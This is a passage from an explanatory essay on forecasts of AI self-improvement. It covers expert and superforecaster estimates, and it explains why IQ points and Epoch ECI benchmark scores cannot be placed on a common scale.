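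AI could also produce a burst of progress that doesn't last. If software uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed, no matter how capable the AI is. AI might quickly use up such gains, which are easy to check, while people made slower progress on the basic design of models. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that AI will become central to its own development but that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential. He expects more repetition and waste as companies add more agents and computing power.

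Forecasters disagree less than they seem to. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, respondents estimated the chance that the combined growth of computing power and algorithms would triple in speed by 2029. The typical expert said 20 percent, and the typical superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate forecasts) said 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast and the survey's could both be about right, because an AI might be able to build its successor without speeding up progress.

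### Why IQ points and AI scores have no common scale

The 16 ECI points between the two Claude models cannot meaningfully be compared with the 13 IQ points that a strong breeding programme might gain in a generation. IQ points show where a person ranks among other people, while ECI points summarise which benchmarks an AI system can pass. The size of an ECI point is also arbitrary, since Epoch could multiply every score by ten without changing the information the index gives about any model.

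Giving an AI an IQ test would not solve the problem. A person's total score is useful because every part of the test partly measures the same general ability, but AI abilities are much more uneven. Genewein and colleagues note that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as human-level AI. A model might outscore nearly everyone on vocabulary and do badly on puzzles about shapes, so its total would depend heavily on how many questions of each kind the test contained.

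In theory a common scale exists. Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed defining a system's intelligence as its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. The definition applies to a person, a rat and a language model. But no computer can calculate the score, and the weight of each task depends on which programming language we use to measure simplicity.

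The growth cases also depend on the scale, as Thorstad's chess ratings did. If we replaced I with its logarithm, exponential growth would become linear growth, so the exponent a has no meaning until we decide how to measure intelligence.

Economists partly avoid this by measuring the efficiency of algorithms in a natural unit, the computing power needed for a given result. Their conclusion also doesn't depend on the size of an ECI point. If Epoch made each point half as large, the threshold would fall from 15 to about 7.5 percent a point and the estimate from 9 to about 4.5, so the feedback would still be a little over half as strong as it needs to be. We could compare breeding with AI in the same way if we knew how much faster a programme would raise IQ if its geneticists' own IQs were one point higher, but nobody has measured that.
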